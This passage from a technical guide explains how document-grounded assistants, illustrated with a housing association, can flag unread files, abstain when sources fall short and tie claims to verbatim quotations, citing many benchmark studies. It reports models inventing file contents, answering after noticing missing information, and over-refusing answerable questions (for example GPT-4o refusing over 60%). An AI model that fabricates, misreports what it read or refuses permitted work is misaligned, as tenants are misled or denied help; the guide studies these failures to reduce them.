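The program then passes the status to the model in words. Without this step, a failed extraction often leaves the prompt with a heading such as "Tenant's letter" and nothing beneath it. A better prompt says "rent-letter.pdf: NOT READ. The upload failed and no text is available. Do not describe its contents." In the *Mirage* study, GPT-5.1's accuracy on three benchmarks fell when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, which suggests that it stopped behaving as though it had an image. This offers some support for an explicit status message, but the study measured accuracy rather than fabrication, so it does not show that such a message is enough.

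For that reason the gate should also block claims about unread files. If a tenant asks only for a summary of a letter that never arrived, the program can send a fixed reply without calling the model. Mixed requests are harder to handle, such as when a tenant attaches a letter and asks both what it means and how to report a leak. The program can have the model answer the leak question and put anything about the letter in a separate field, which the gate deletes if the letter is unread. The model could still include a claim about the letter in the main answer, so the gate should search that text for the file name and for phrases such as "your letter", though this will miss some claims. Splitting the request in two before it reaches the model is safer where the software can do so reliably.

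The last step is to tell the tenant what the assistant read. The program should write this part from the record, because a model that can invent a letter can also invent a statement that it read all four pages. Here is an illustrative record for a letter with one scanned page:

```
file:                rent-letter.pdf
arrived:             yes (212 KB)
opened:              yes
pages in file:       4
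pages with text:     1, 2, 4
pages without text:  3
text left out:       none
status:              partial
```

And this is the reply it produces, with the first sentence written by the program and the rest by the model:

> I could read pages 1, 2 and 4 of rent-letter.pdf, but I got no text from page 3. According to the pages I read, your rent goes up to £612 a month from 1 April. I didn't find a deadline for objecting, but it may be on page 3. Could you send a photo of that page or type it out?

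The reply gives the tenant the part of the answer that the assistant has and names the one page to send again.

### Answering from part of a document

A source marked partial needs different rules from one marked unread. Blocking every answer would waste the three readable pages, but some kinds of statement are unsafe unless the assistant has read the whole source.

An assistant can say that something is in the letter after reading only the page it is on, but it needs to have read every page to say that something is not in the letter, to give a total or a count, or to claim that one clause is the only one on its subject. In the example above, the assistant could accurately say "I didn't find a deadline on the pages I could read", but "the letter gives no deadline" would be a fabrication, because nothing the assistant read supports it.

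In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, William Jeffries (2026) reports finding a search error in an AI research assistant for the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which has a digitised archive of 17,807 historical documents. One tool searched for a word inside a document but stopped after the first million characters of each field. When it found nothing, it still reported that it had searched the full text. In one document of 1,031,201 characters, the word first appeared at position 1,000,072, so the tool reported no match and the assistant had no reason to doubt that the word was absent.

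A statement from a page the assistant did read can still mislead if an unread page contains an exception. Page 1 of the letter may announce the new rent, and page 3 may exempt tenants who moved in during the past year. A program can't tell which unread pages contain exceptions, but it can require the warning about page 3 to appear beside the new rent instead of at the end of a long reply. It can also apply a stricter rule to topics where an error would harm the tenant most. The association might decide, for example, that the assistant should not interpret any part of an eviction letter until it has every page.

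A long document can have the same problem even when the file is intact. If the program puts only the first 40 pages of a 90-page tenancy agreement into the model's input, the status is partial. Splitting the agreement and processing each part separately can restore full coverage, but only if every part is recorded as processed.

### Failures that look like success

Every check so far can pass while the model receives the wrong text. Scans are the most familiar case. Character-recognition software turns a picture of a page into text, and a faint or crooked scan may produce plenty of characters that make no sense, which a character count will not catch. The program can measure what share of the words appear in a dictionary, or use the confidence score that much of this software supplies, and mark poor pages as unread. Neither check helps much with a single misread digit, because "23 days" is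 as plausible as "28 days" and the software may give both a high confidence score. For dates and amounts from a scan, showing the tenant that part of the image beside the figure and asking whether they match is safer.

Failures in search tools can be harder to notice, because everything the tools return may be correct. In the Polish archive, a search by date returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches, but the tool's output opened with "Found 20 document(s)". The limit was not visible to the assistant, so it could not detect that the other 4,752 were missing. The same tool could hide results for 90 different years.

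The fault was in the *formatter*, the code that turns a tool's result into the text that a model reads. To test how much the wording mattered, Jeffries gave models the same results in two versions, one with the misleading wording and one that stated the missing facts, such as that the tool was showing the first 20 of 4,772 documents and that the list was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered every case five times under both versions. Jeffries used 8 of the 40 cases to settle the grading rules. The results for the other 32 are below, with each percentage based on 120 answers.

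| What the output left out | Unsupported claims, misleading wording | Unsupported claims, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| That the list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The 62% is lower than the others partly because Jeffries counted only claims about the whole archive and allowed "the search returned 20 documents", which is true. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to this narrower wording in the 1920 example, but a user could still easily take its answer to mean that there were only 20.

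Clear wording and labels did little to stop the models from confusing identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers for something unrelated. A model that requested a scan by its document number got a real page from the wrong item, with no error. The code has to prevent this, for example by rejecting any scan number that does not begin with "scan". The housing association would face the same risk if its tenancy and repair numbers overlapped.

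A second model that checks the first one's answers would not have caught these errors, because it would have checked them against the same misleading tool output. Jeffries wrote false answers, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. For the first three kinds of omission, all three models accepted all 30 false answers when the output was worded misleadingly and rejected all 30 when it was worded clearly.

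Jeffries then took 46 false answers that the models had given, and varied both the evidence the checkers saw and the question they were asked. When the checkers saw only the tool's output, they accepted 96% of the answers as supported and 98% as correct. When they also saw the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported but none as correct. So any check that compares an answer with its source, including a check on quotations, also depends on the text that the extractor or tool passed on.

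These results come from one system and from cases that Jeffries chose because they were known to fail, so they do not show how common such faults are. The models had only one tool result and could not search again, though they could in real use. The clear wording combined facts with instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, and the experiment did not separate their effects. An operator can still copy the whole approach, since adding a few words to a tool's output takes almost no effort. The added words should cover what the tool searched, whether it cut the list short, and which values are estimates.

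Finding the faulty formatters can also take little effort. Jeffries wrote a short prompt asking a coding assistant to list every formatter in a system and compare its text with what the code actually did. On an old copy of the archive's software, Codex and Claude Code each found both faults that were still live, and together they reported twelve more. The prompt also found faults in two popular open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the fix. Jeffries already knew about the archive's faults when writing the prompt, so these results are weak evidence of how many others it would miss.

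When a user uploads an office file, the text the model receives can differ from what the user sees, even if the upload succeeds. The user sees the document as Word, Excel or PowerPoint displays it, while the model receives whatever text an extractor took from the file. Li (2026) calls this problem *extraction divergence* in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*.

Spreadsheets that show figures in thousands are an everyday example. A cell can store 1,000,000 with a number format that makes Excel display it as $1,000. Li ran seven widely used spreadsheet extractors on such a cell. Six returned 1,000,000, and only Apache Tika returned the displayed figure. If the housing association publishes a service-charge budget under the heading "£000", a cell may store 48,000 and display 48. A resident correctly reads it as £48,000. The assistant receives the heading and the stored number, so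 it may report £48 million, which would match the extracted text exactly.

Li looked for such features in 2,229 real files from government collections and open-data sites, and found number formats that materially changed a displayed value in 7% of the spreadsheets. Word documents more often lose text, because some extractors read only the main body. Of the Word files, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header, 13% in footnotes and 12% in text boxes. Extractors also sometimes pass on text that users don't normally see. Several include speaker notes, which appeared in 71% of presentations, and 6% of spreadsheets had a hidden sheet. An assistant might then quote an old draft rent table that residents can't find in the file.

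Li's proposed defence, Prism, works out what the user would see. For most features it needs only the file, because the published standard for office documents specifies how a number format changes a value and when text is hidden. Prism applies those rules and passes the resulting text to the model. It can also run beside an existing extractor and report where the two disagree. When layout matters, as with the order of text boxes on a slide, the file alone may not determine what the user sees, so Prism displays the document in two separate programs, has a vision model read both images, and flags the passage as ambiguous if the two readings differ.

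On Li's test files, three current models always answered as a human reader would when given Prism's text, and always answered wrongly when given the ordinary extraction. The part of Prism that works from the file alone doesn't yet handle text in spreadsheet charts or the content of presentations, and it doesn't help with bad scans.

A program can confirm that a photograph arrived but not that the model used it. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the image, since an answer that does not change may not depend on it. They report that in a companion study of heart-imaging models, a system with such comparisons built in cut the rate of invented images to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. An unchanged answer is only a warning sign, however, because a model could correctly guess from the tenant's question alone that a photo shows mould.

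### False alarms and processing time

A strict gate will also stop usable files. Double-sided scans often include blank backs, and a signature page may hold too few words to pass a character count. A check for the word "attached" can flag a tenant's message about "the attached garage" when no file is missing. These errors can trigger needless requests to send a file, and a tenant who gets the same request twice may give up.

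Li tested Prism's checking mode for false alarms on 193 harmless office files. The mode flagged five, or 2.6%, although several of those did contain text that a reader would not see. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most files are fine. Suppose the housing association receives 200 attachments a week, 10 of them faulty. A gate that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 2.6% of the other 190 will raise about 15 alarms, 5 of them false. If only 2 files are faulty, about 5 of the 7 alarms will be false.

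The response should therefore depend on how certain the fault is. An empty upload is certainly a fault, so the gate can block any claim about it. A page with few characters might be unreadable, so the program can try character recognition first. If that finds nothing, the program can let the assistant answer from the other pages and mention the gap. The assistant doesn't need to mention a blank page once the program has confirmed that the image is blank.

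The basic checks take very little time, since the program only reads logs and counts pages and characters. Li found that the part of Prism that works from the file alone took about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a common extractor. Displaying the document and having a vision model read it took about 12 seconds. Li estimated that about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and nearly all presentations would need that slower step. If 100 of the association's weekly attachments are Word files, about 21 would need it. That would add only about four minutes of processing a week, though the tenant who sent each file would wait about 12 seconds longer for a reply.

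The association's own policy documents don't add to that wait, because staff can run the slow checks once, when they add or replace a file, and correct any problem before a tenant asks about the policy.

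## Abstaining when a readable source does not hold the answer

Suppose a tenant asks the example housing association's assistant how much compensation they will get for three days without heating. The repairs policy opens, every page yields text, and the search finds the section on boilers. That section explains how to report a fault and how soon an engineer will come, but it doesn't mention compensation. The program records the source as complete, so it does not block an answer. Only a reader who understands both the question and the passage can tell that the answer is missing.

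A relevant passage makes it easier to invent an answer. It supplies most of the words an answer would need, and often a figure the model could misuse. For example, the model could present a £50 charge for missing an appointment as compensation. The passage may also contain only half the answer, or contradict another passage.

### Six ways a source can fall short

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, sort these defects into six types. The housing examples and replies are illustrative.

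| Defect | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The policy covers boiler repairs but not compensation | Explain the repair and name what is missing |
| Contradiction | One policy promises a repair in 14 days, another in 28 | Give both figures and refer the conflict to staff |
| Ambiguity | The rule on dogs depends on the type of tenancy | Ask which type the tenant has |
| False premise | A tenant asks when their parking permit expires, but the association issues none | Correct the premise |
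| Wrong level of detail | A tenant asks for the average repair time, and the file describes two repairs | Describe the two repairs and give no average |
| Matter of opinion | A tenant asks which of two flats is nicer, and the file gives their floor areas | Give the floor areas and leave the choice to the tenant |

To test models on these defects, the researchers took questions that leading models could answer and damaged either the question or the accompanying passage. They used 176 kinds of damage at three strengths. A competent reader could still answer after the mildest damage, but the right response after the two stronger levels was to refuse. In an example of ambiguity from the conference version of the paper (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), they replaced "the East India Company" with "the company" in a question about when it took control of India, and added a sentence about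 the Dutch East India Company to the passage.

Among more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. GPT-4o missed just 4.3% of the refusals it should have made with a single document, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions had mild damage, so it may refuse less often on clean text. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals generally made more needless ones.

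Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the model named the right defect, so 73.0% understates how often Claude Sonnet 4 declined. But the reason for a refusal matters to a tenant because it determines what they should do next. Models tended to default to "missing information", which accounted for a quarter of all their responses in the single-document test. An assistant that did this would tell a dog owner that the policy doesn't cover dogs, when it should have asked about their tenancy.

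Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be worse than ordinary models at abstaining when information is missing. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including maths problems cut down to the final question, without the facts needed to answer it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, sometimes after expressing doubt in their working. Allowing more working generally improved accuracy on answerable problems but reduced abstention further.

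### What newer models score

Both benchmarks date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Later tests show that the problem remains, but they use different questions, so their scores don't show how far models have improved.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions that each need a chain of lookups with a defect somewhere in it. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could search Wikipedia up to eight times. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. Models did best on false premises and worst on questions that lacked a necessary detail, where no model scored above 11.6%. When models declined, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time, so they mostly failed by not declining. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and gave no instruction about abstaining,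 so a well-configured assistant might do better.

Needless refusals appear less common than GPT-4o's result suggests. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of answering from retrieved passages, GPT-5 abstained on 6.5% of the questions it had enough information to answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.6%.

A model can also abstain often regardless of whether the right answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points for Astra. Some of Astra's abstentions were probably justified, since a model may not know which listed answer is right. But an operator who saw only the 63.0%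 might credit Astra with noticing missing answers, although most of its abstentions had another cause.

### Telling the model to abstain

The cheapest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. The association might use this one:

> Answer only from the passages below. If they leave part of the question unanswered, name that part and do not fill it in from general knowledge. If two passages disagree, give both versions and point out the disagreement.

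Such instructions work well when the answer is plainly absent. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages and told them to abstain if the information was insufficient. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then planted a wrong answer in an otherwise genuine passage, for example by changing the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient made little difference.

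Setiawan's standard is strict, because a model could detect the false name only from memory when nothing else in the passages contradicted it. The result still shows that telling a model to check for an answer doesn't lead it to check whether that answer is right, so the method doesn't protect against an outdated policy.

The same instruction can also have too little effect on one task and too much on another. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 an abstention prompt based on AbstentionBench. On FaithEval, where the right response was always to abstain, the prompt raised abstention from 5% to 39%. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against evidence that is sometimes insufficient, it raised abstention from 32% to 84%, and accuracy fell from 63% to 40%.

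Examples can help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared prompts on six models that could search. These are the averages.

| Prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction to consider abstaining | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of good abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |
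| Judge answerability first, then answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Results varied widely between models. With the plain instruction, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.3% to 65.8%, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct's rose slightly and its abstention improved by 16 points.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the share of questions that the documents can't answer. If 100 of the association's 1,000 weekly questions are unanswerable, changes as large as those in the "examples" row would prevent about 13 unsupported answers and lose about 16 right ones. If 300 are unanswerable, the same changes would prevent about 40 and lose about 13. The association should therefore measure that share before it strengthens the wording.

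### Checking answerability before writing

An operator can also separate deciding whether to answer from writing the answer. In a first call, a model receives the question and the passages but must not answer. It splits the question into parts and, for each part, copies the sentence that would answer it or returns "none". It also reports whether any two passages give different answers. The program then makes a second call that requests answers only to the parts that have a supporting sentence.

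Having a scoring model judge whether the evidence is sufficient catches more gaps than an instruction alone, but it can also block many correct answers. The *Twin Worlds* comparison included an existing method of this kind, Sufficient Context. With GPT-5.1, it raised abstention on FaithEval to 71%, compared with 39% for the instruction alone. On MIRAGE, a collection of factual questions unrelated to the *Mirage* image study, GPT-5.1 answered 91% correctly without any check. The check withheld half of the answers, and the share answered correctly fell to 45%.

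Some of the lost answers may have come from the model's memory instead of the passages. The association would want to block those, because a remembered repair time may belong to another landlord. But losing half of all answers would make the assistant nearly useless, so the association needs to test the check on its own answerable questions and use the results to set the cut-off.

The check should test for contradictions separately, because a passage that contradicts another still contains a complete answer. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction, but many models relied on one source without comparing it with the others. An extra model call adds delay, and the checking model can misread a passage, as the writing model can.

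### Gating the finished answer

A gate works at the other end, scoring an answer after the model has written it and blocking it if the score is poor. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built one from three measurements:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

The program requests three answers, and A is the share that agree with the majority. P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. S rises as support on these measures weakens, and the gate blocks any answer with S above 0.55.

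Hintsanen compared four conditions: no intervention, an instruction to abstain, the gate, and both together. The test had 50 items, ten of each of five kinds. One kind was answerable. The other four had no answer in the text, two contradictory sources, related text that lacked the answer, or a demand for a confident answer to an unanswerable question. A perfect system would abstain on those 40 items, or 80% of the test. Each cell below gives accuracy, hallucination and abstention in that order, and accuracy includes correct abstentions.

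| Model | No intervention | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62%, 38%, 42% | 98%, 0%, 82% | 80%, 20%, 60% | 98%, 0%, 82% |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 30%, 50% | 98%, 0%, 82% | 82%, 18%, 62% | 98%, 0%, 82% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50%, 50%, 30% | 94%, 6%, 76% | 76%, 24%, 56% | 96%, 4%, 78% |

Most of the improvement came from the instruction. Adding the gate changed nothing for two of the models and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 2 percentage points, which is one item. Hintsanen also reports that the instruction caused 10% over-abstention in the two GPT-4o models, but that is only one of the ten answerable questions.

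On contradictory sources, the gate alone let through seven of ten unsupported answers from both GPT-4o models. The model had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, using words from the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports here are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C. An answer with all three would have an S of about 0.54, still just under the limit.

The gate did better in a second test, which used 100 questions with no supporting text. With the instruction, both GPT-4o models abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The gate blocked between 98 and 100 answers from each model, so it can compensate for a model that follows instructions poorly. In this test, though, a line of code that checked for an empty text field would have had the same effect.

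The experiment used few items and three old models from one company, so it is better evidence of how each method fails than of how often it fails.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a gate that tests whether an answer depends on the passages. The gate replaces dates and the names of people, organisations and places with invented ones throughout the question and the passages. It does this three times, with different substitutes, and has the model answer each version. If the original answer was "P&G" and the gate changed P&G to "Nova", a model that relies on the text should now answer "Nova". The gate then restores the original names and dates in each answer and abstains if too few answers match the original.

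With GPT-5.1, this gate abstained on 70% of FaithEval questions, almost as many as the Sufficient Context check. On MIRAGE it abstained on only 0.5%, and 93% of the answers were right. That is a much better balance between abstaining and answering, but it requires three extra answers for every question. The method has a weakness for the association's purposes, because many answers contain no name to replace. If the model invents "£50 compensation", all three versions could produce the same figure, and the answer would pass the gate.

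Comparing the answer with the model's memory is less suitable for local documents. Setiawan had models answer a second time without the passages, and blocked the first answer if the second was confident and different. This cut the answers given to misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A model has probably never seen the association's policies, so its memory would offer no useful comparison. If it remembers that landlords generally allow 28 days for repairs, this check could even block the association's correct figure of 14 days.

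### Why models answer despite signs of the gap

Models often encounter evidence that something is missing and answer anyway. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models on tasks that contained a reason to stop, which they could find along the way. Claude Opus 4.7 found the reason but carried on in 17.5% of runs, and failed to find it in only 1.0%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 34.0% and 16.5%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted reasoning models partway through unsolvable maths problems and asked for an answer. In some cases, the model had kept reasoning until it reached the length limit when left uninterrupted. In more than half of those cases, it correctly replied "I don't know" at some point when stopped earlier.

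Two 2026 studies looked for the same pattern inside the models. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity separates possible from impossible maths and code questions before the model writes anything. This signal is almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, so training a model to refuse those requests can't be expected to teach it to decline unanswerable questions.

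Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced how ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters settle on a response. From a model's scores for each possible first token, the researchers defined a margin:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models carry information about which questions are answerable. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

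The researchers then identified the parts of each model that affect this margin, typically about 5% of its components. Those that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A stronger instruction in the prompt has the same drawback.

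Nguyen and colleagues did better with a more selective method, training a small program to read the components individually and predict whether the question was answerable. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, and overall accuracy rose by 12.2 points. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which fits the published averages, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the benefit came from the models answering more of the answerable questions.

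These experiments used small open models. They make it plausible that larger commercial models fail in a similar way, but they don't establish it. Also, people who use a model only through a supplier's service normally can't read its internal activity.

### Training the model to stop

A little training might be enough to make a model act on relevant information it already has. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tried this with a single problem. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, given the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it.

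The model writes 32 attempts at the problem without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the same model has an instruction to answer if the information allows it and otherwise abstain. The copy goes through those attempts and gives its own probability for every possible next token at each step. Training then makes the model's probabilities more like the copy's by reducing

loss = average over steps of Σ p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

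Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, q(v) is the copy's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is zero when p and q agree. The training doesn't require anyone to supply a right answer or label the problem as unanswerable. After ten rounds of training, the model runs without the instruction.

Li and Gu tested the results on 744 problems in maths, history and science, some with necessary facts removed.

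| Model | Version | Correct on answerable problems | Correct on unanswerable problems | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| | With instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| | After training | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 92.1% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| | With instruction | 90.0% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| | After training | 89.1% | 85.9% | 2.6% |
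| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 84.7% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
| | With instruction | 82.6% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| | After training | 83.8% | 64.1% | 0.3% |

Training lowered performance on answerable problems by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 3.0 for Qwen3-8B, but it raised correct abstention by 38 to 39 points. The smallest model did better with the instruction than with the training.

Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests why training helped. Before training, the model noticed the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable problems but still answered 42.7% of those. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. As a control, Li and Gu trained another copy on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored, and that copy did not improve.

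None of this tested whether the model detects that a housing policy omits compensation. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. Longer training increased needless abstention on hard science questions, where a model that can't produce the answer can wrongly treat information as missing. The method also relies on a model that already responds to the instruction, so an operator should try the instruction first.

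Broader training can help too. Muhamed and colleagues compared open OLMo-2 models trained only to imitate good replies with versions trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. The further-trained versions refused more accurately at every size, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the largest OLMo-2 model reached only 19.3% refusal accuracy, so a large relative improvement can leave a model unfit to use.

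Operators who run an open model can instead increase abstention without retraining it. Liu and colleagues monitored the model's internal activity as it reasoned, and prompted it to abstain once that activity showed strong signs that the question was unanswerable. On one set of maths problems, Qwen3-14B's abstention rose from 54% to 78%, and its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

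### Searching again

When the retrieved passages lack an answer, the assistant can search again, since the missing compensation rates may be in another policy. But search can also make models less likely to abstain when they should. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues compared nine models with and without search. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten newer models in *HopRefusalBench*, including GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 28.5% to 25.2%.

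The cause seems to be what a search returns. Few documents record that something is unknown or that a question is based on a mistake, while many contain what looks like an answer. The models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time when everything retrieved pointed to the lack of an answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when everything appeared to support one.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues expanded the collection with documents that explained why each question had no answer. Abstention improved by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low. The association has an easier option because it writes its own policies. It can add "This policy does not set compensation" to the section on boiler repairs, so that the search returns the warning with the rest of the section.

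The program should also limit the number of searches. For the older model o4-mini, the first search brought most of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse. In *HopRefusalBench*, some models used all eight searches and never produced a reply. When that happens, the program needs to tell the tenant that the search found no answer.

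Earlier messages can also affect whether a model abstains. After a run of answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. If a tenant's latest question makes sense on its own, the answerability check can run on it without the rest of the chat.

### Answering the part the source supports

A source that lacks one fact often contains others the tenant needs. Suppose the repairs policy has this illustrative section:

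> 4.2 Tenants should report a loss of heating on the repairs line, which is open at all hours. From October to April, an engineer will attend within 24 hours.

In January, a tenant asks how to report a broken boiler, how soon someone will come, and how much compensation they will get for three days without heating. A good reply would be:

> You can call the repairs line at any hour. An engineer should come within 24 hours of your report (Repairs Policy, section 4.2). I didn't find anything about compensation in the passages I checked, so I can't tell you whether you would get any. A housing officer can check for you.

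The tenant can act on this answer immediately and knows which question is still open. If the assistant had only said "I can't answer that", it would have withheld the repairs line from someone with no heating. Saying "You are not entitled to compensation" would have been a fabrication, because a policy that doesn't mention compensation doesn't rule it out.

The answerability check makes such replies easier to build. The program gives the writing model only the two parts of the question that have a supporting sentence, and the program itself adds the statement that no answer about compensation was found. The model then has less opportunity to add that landlords usually pay £10 a day. As with a partly read letter, the statement should refer only to the passages the search returned.

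The search may miss a passage that contains an exception. If section 4.2 begins "Subject to Schedule 2", for instance, the exception may be in Schedule 2. A program can look for phrases such as "subject to" and "except as set out in" and fetch the text they refer to. If it can't fetch that text, it can treat that part of the question as unanswered.

Published scores are little help in judging how well models give partial answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count a partial answer as an abstention, and Muhamed and colleagues had models either answer or give a single refusal code. To measure partial answers, an operator should grade each part of a question separately, so the boiler question counts as two answers and one abstention.

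## Tying each claim to a passage in an existing document

The reply about the broken boiler cited section 4.2 of the repairs policy for the 24-hour visit. Source-pinning makes such a reference checkable by having the model copy out the words it relies on, which a program then looks for in the document. This catches invented sources and quotations. It is less effective against claims that go beyond the quotation, and even strong models often make such claims.

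### Building a claim record

The association first gives every document a permanent identifier and a version number, and it keeps each version unchanged. When staff revise the repairs policy, they add version 8 and mark version 7 as withdrawn. An officer who later investigates a complaint can see the exact wording the assistant used when it answered. Each section needs its own identifier too, because a tenant given a reference to the whole policy might have to search 40 pages.

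When a question arrives, the search places passages in the model's input, each labeled with an identifier. The model returns its answer as a list of claims, each with the identifier of a passage and a short quotation from it. The program adds document titles and web addresses from its own records, so the model never writes them. If the program builds the reply only from these claims, the reply can't include a sentence that has no source.

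The program then checks that the document exists, that this version is in force and that the quotation appears in the section. Next, a person or a second model checks whether the quotation supports the whole claim. If it doesn't, the system looks for a better quotation, narrows the claim to what the quotation supports, or drops it.

Here is an illustrative record for the boiler answer. The last four lines hold the results of the checks.

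```
claim:           If you lose your heating between October and April,
                 an engineer should come within 24 hours.
document:        repairs-policy, version 7
section:         4.2
quotation:       "Tenants should report a loss of heating on the
                 repairs line, which is open at all hours. From
                 October to April, an engineer will attend within
                 24 hours."
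document found:  yes
words found:     yes
support:         full
action:          keep
```

The quotation needs both sentences. The one with the 24-hour limit doesn't mention heating, so on its own it would seem to apply to any repair.

In the next record, the quotation supports the amount but not the deadline.

```
claim:           You can claim a £150 decorating allowance within
                 28 days of moving in.
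document:        new-tenant-guide, version 3
section:         2.1
quotation:       "New tenants may claim a decorating allowance
                 of £150."
document found:  yes
words found:     yes
support:         partial (the quotation gives no deadline)
action:          look for the deadline; if none, remove it
```

A tenant who checks this quotation will find the £150 and may assume that the 28 days comes from the same place.

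### What each check guarantees

| Guarantee | How to establish it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | A program looks up the identifier and version | The document may have nothing to do with the claim |
| The words are in it | A program searches the stored text for the quotation | The words may cover only part of the claim |
| The words establish the claim | A person or a model compares the two | The document may be wrong |

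An assistant that only adds links to its answers guarantees at most that the linked documents exist. A *verbatim check* searches the document for the quoted words. If it requires a perfect match, it will reject accurate quotations over a curly quotation mark or a line break. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, therefore ignored differences in capitals, spacing, dashes and quotation marks. The program should not accept other near matches, because "£150" and "£160" differ by a single character.

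Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with an ellipsis, provided that the fragments appeared in the right order and at least two of them had ten or more characters. That rule is riskier because it can accept a quotation that reverses the meaning of the source. If the pet policy reads "Tenants may keep one cat. They need written permission to keep a dog in a flat," the quotation "Tenants may keep … a dog in a flat" would pass. The association could ban ellipses and lose little, since for thirteen of the fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested, at most 2.1% of citations used one. It should also set a minimum length, because a quotation of only "28 days" could match dozens of unrelated passages.

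The program searches the text that the extractor produced, so a misread digit in a scan will pass the check.

*Claim support* means that the cited passage establishes everything the claim says. A text search cannot check this, because the claim and the passage usually use different words.

### How often quotations support the whole claim

Zhang and colleagues measured all of these steps on medical questions. They took four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had GPT-4o mini write three questions from each of 74 subsections. One question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a choice with a patient. For each of the 222 questions, they gave fourteen models from six companies the same guideline sections and told them to answer in two or three short sentences, following each claim with a section identifier and a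 short verbatim quotation.

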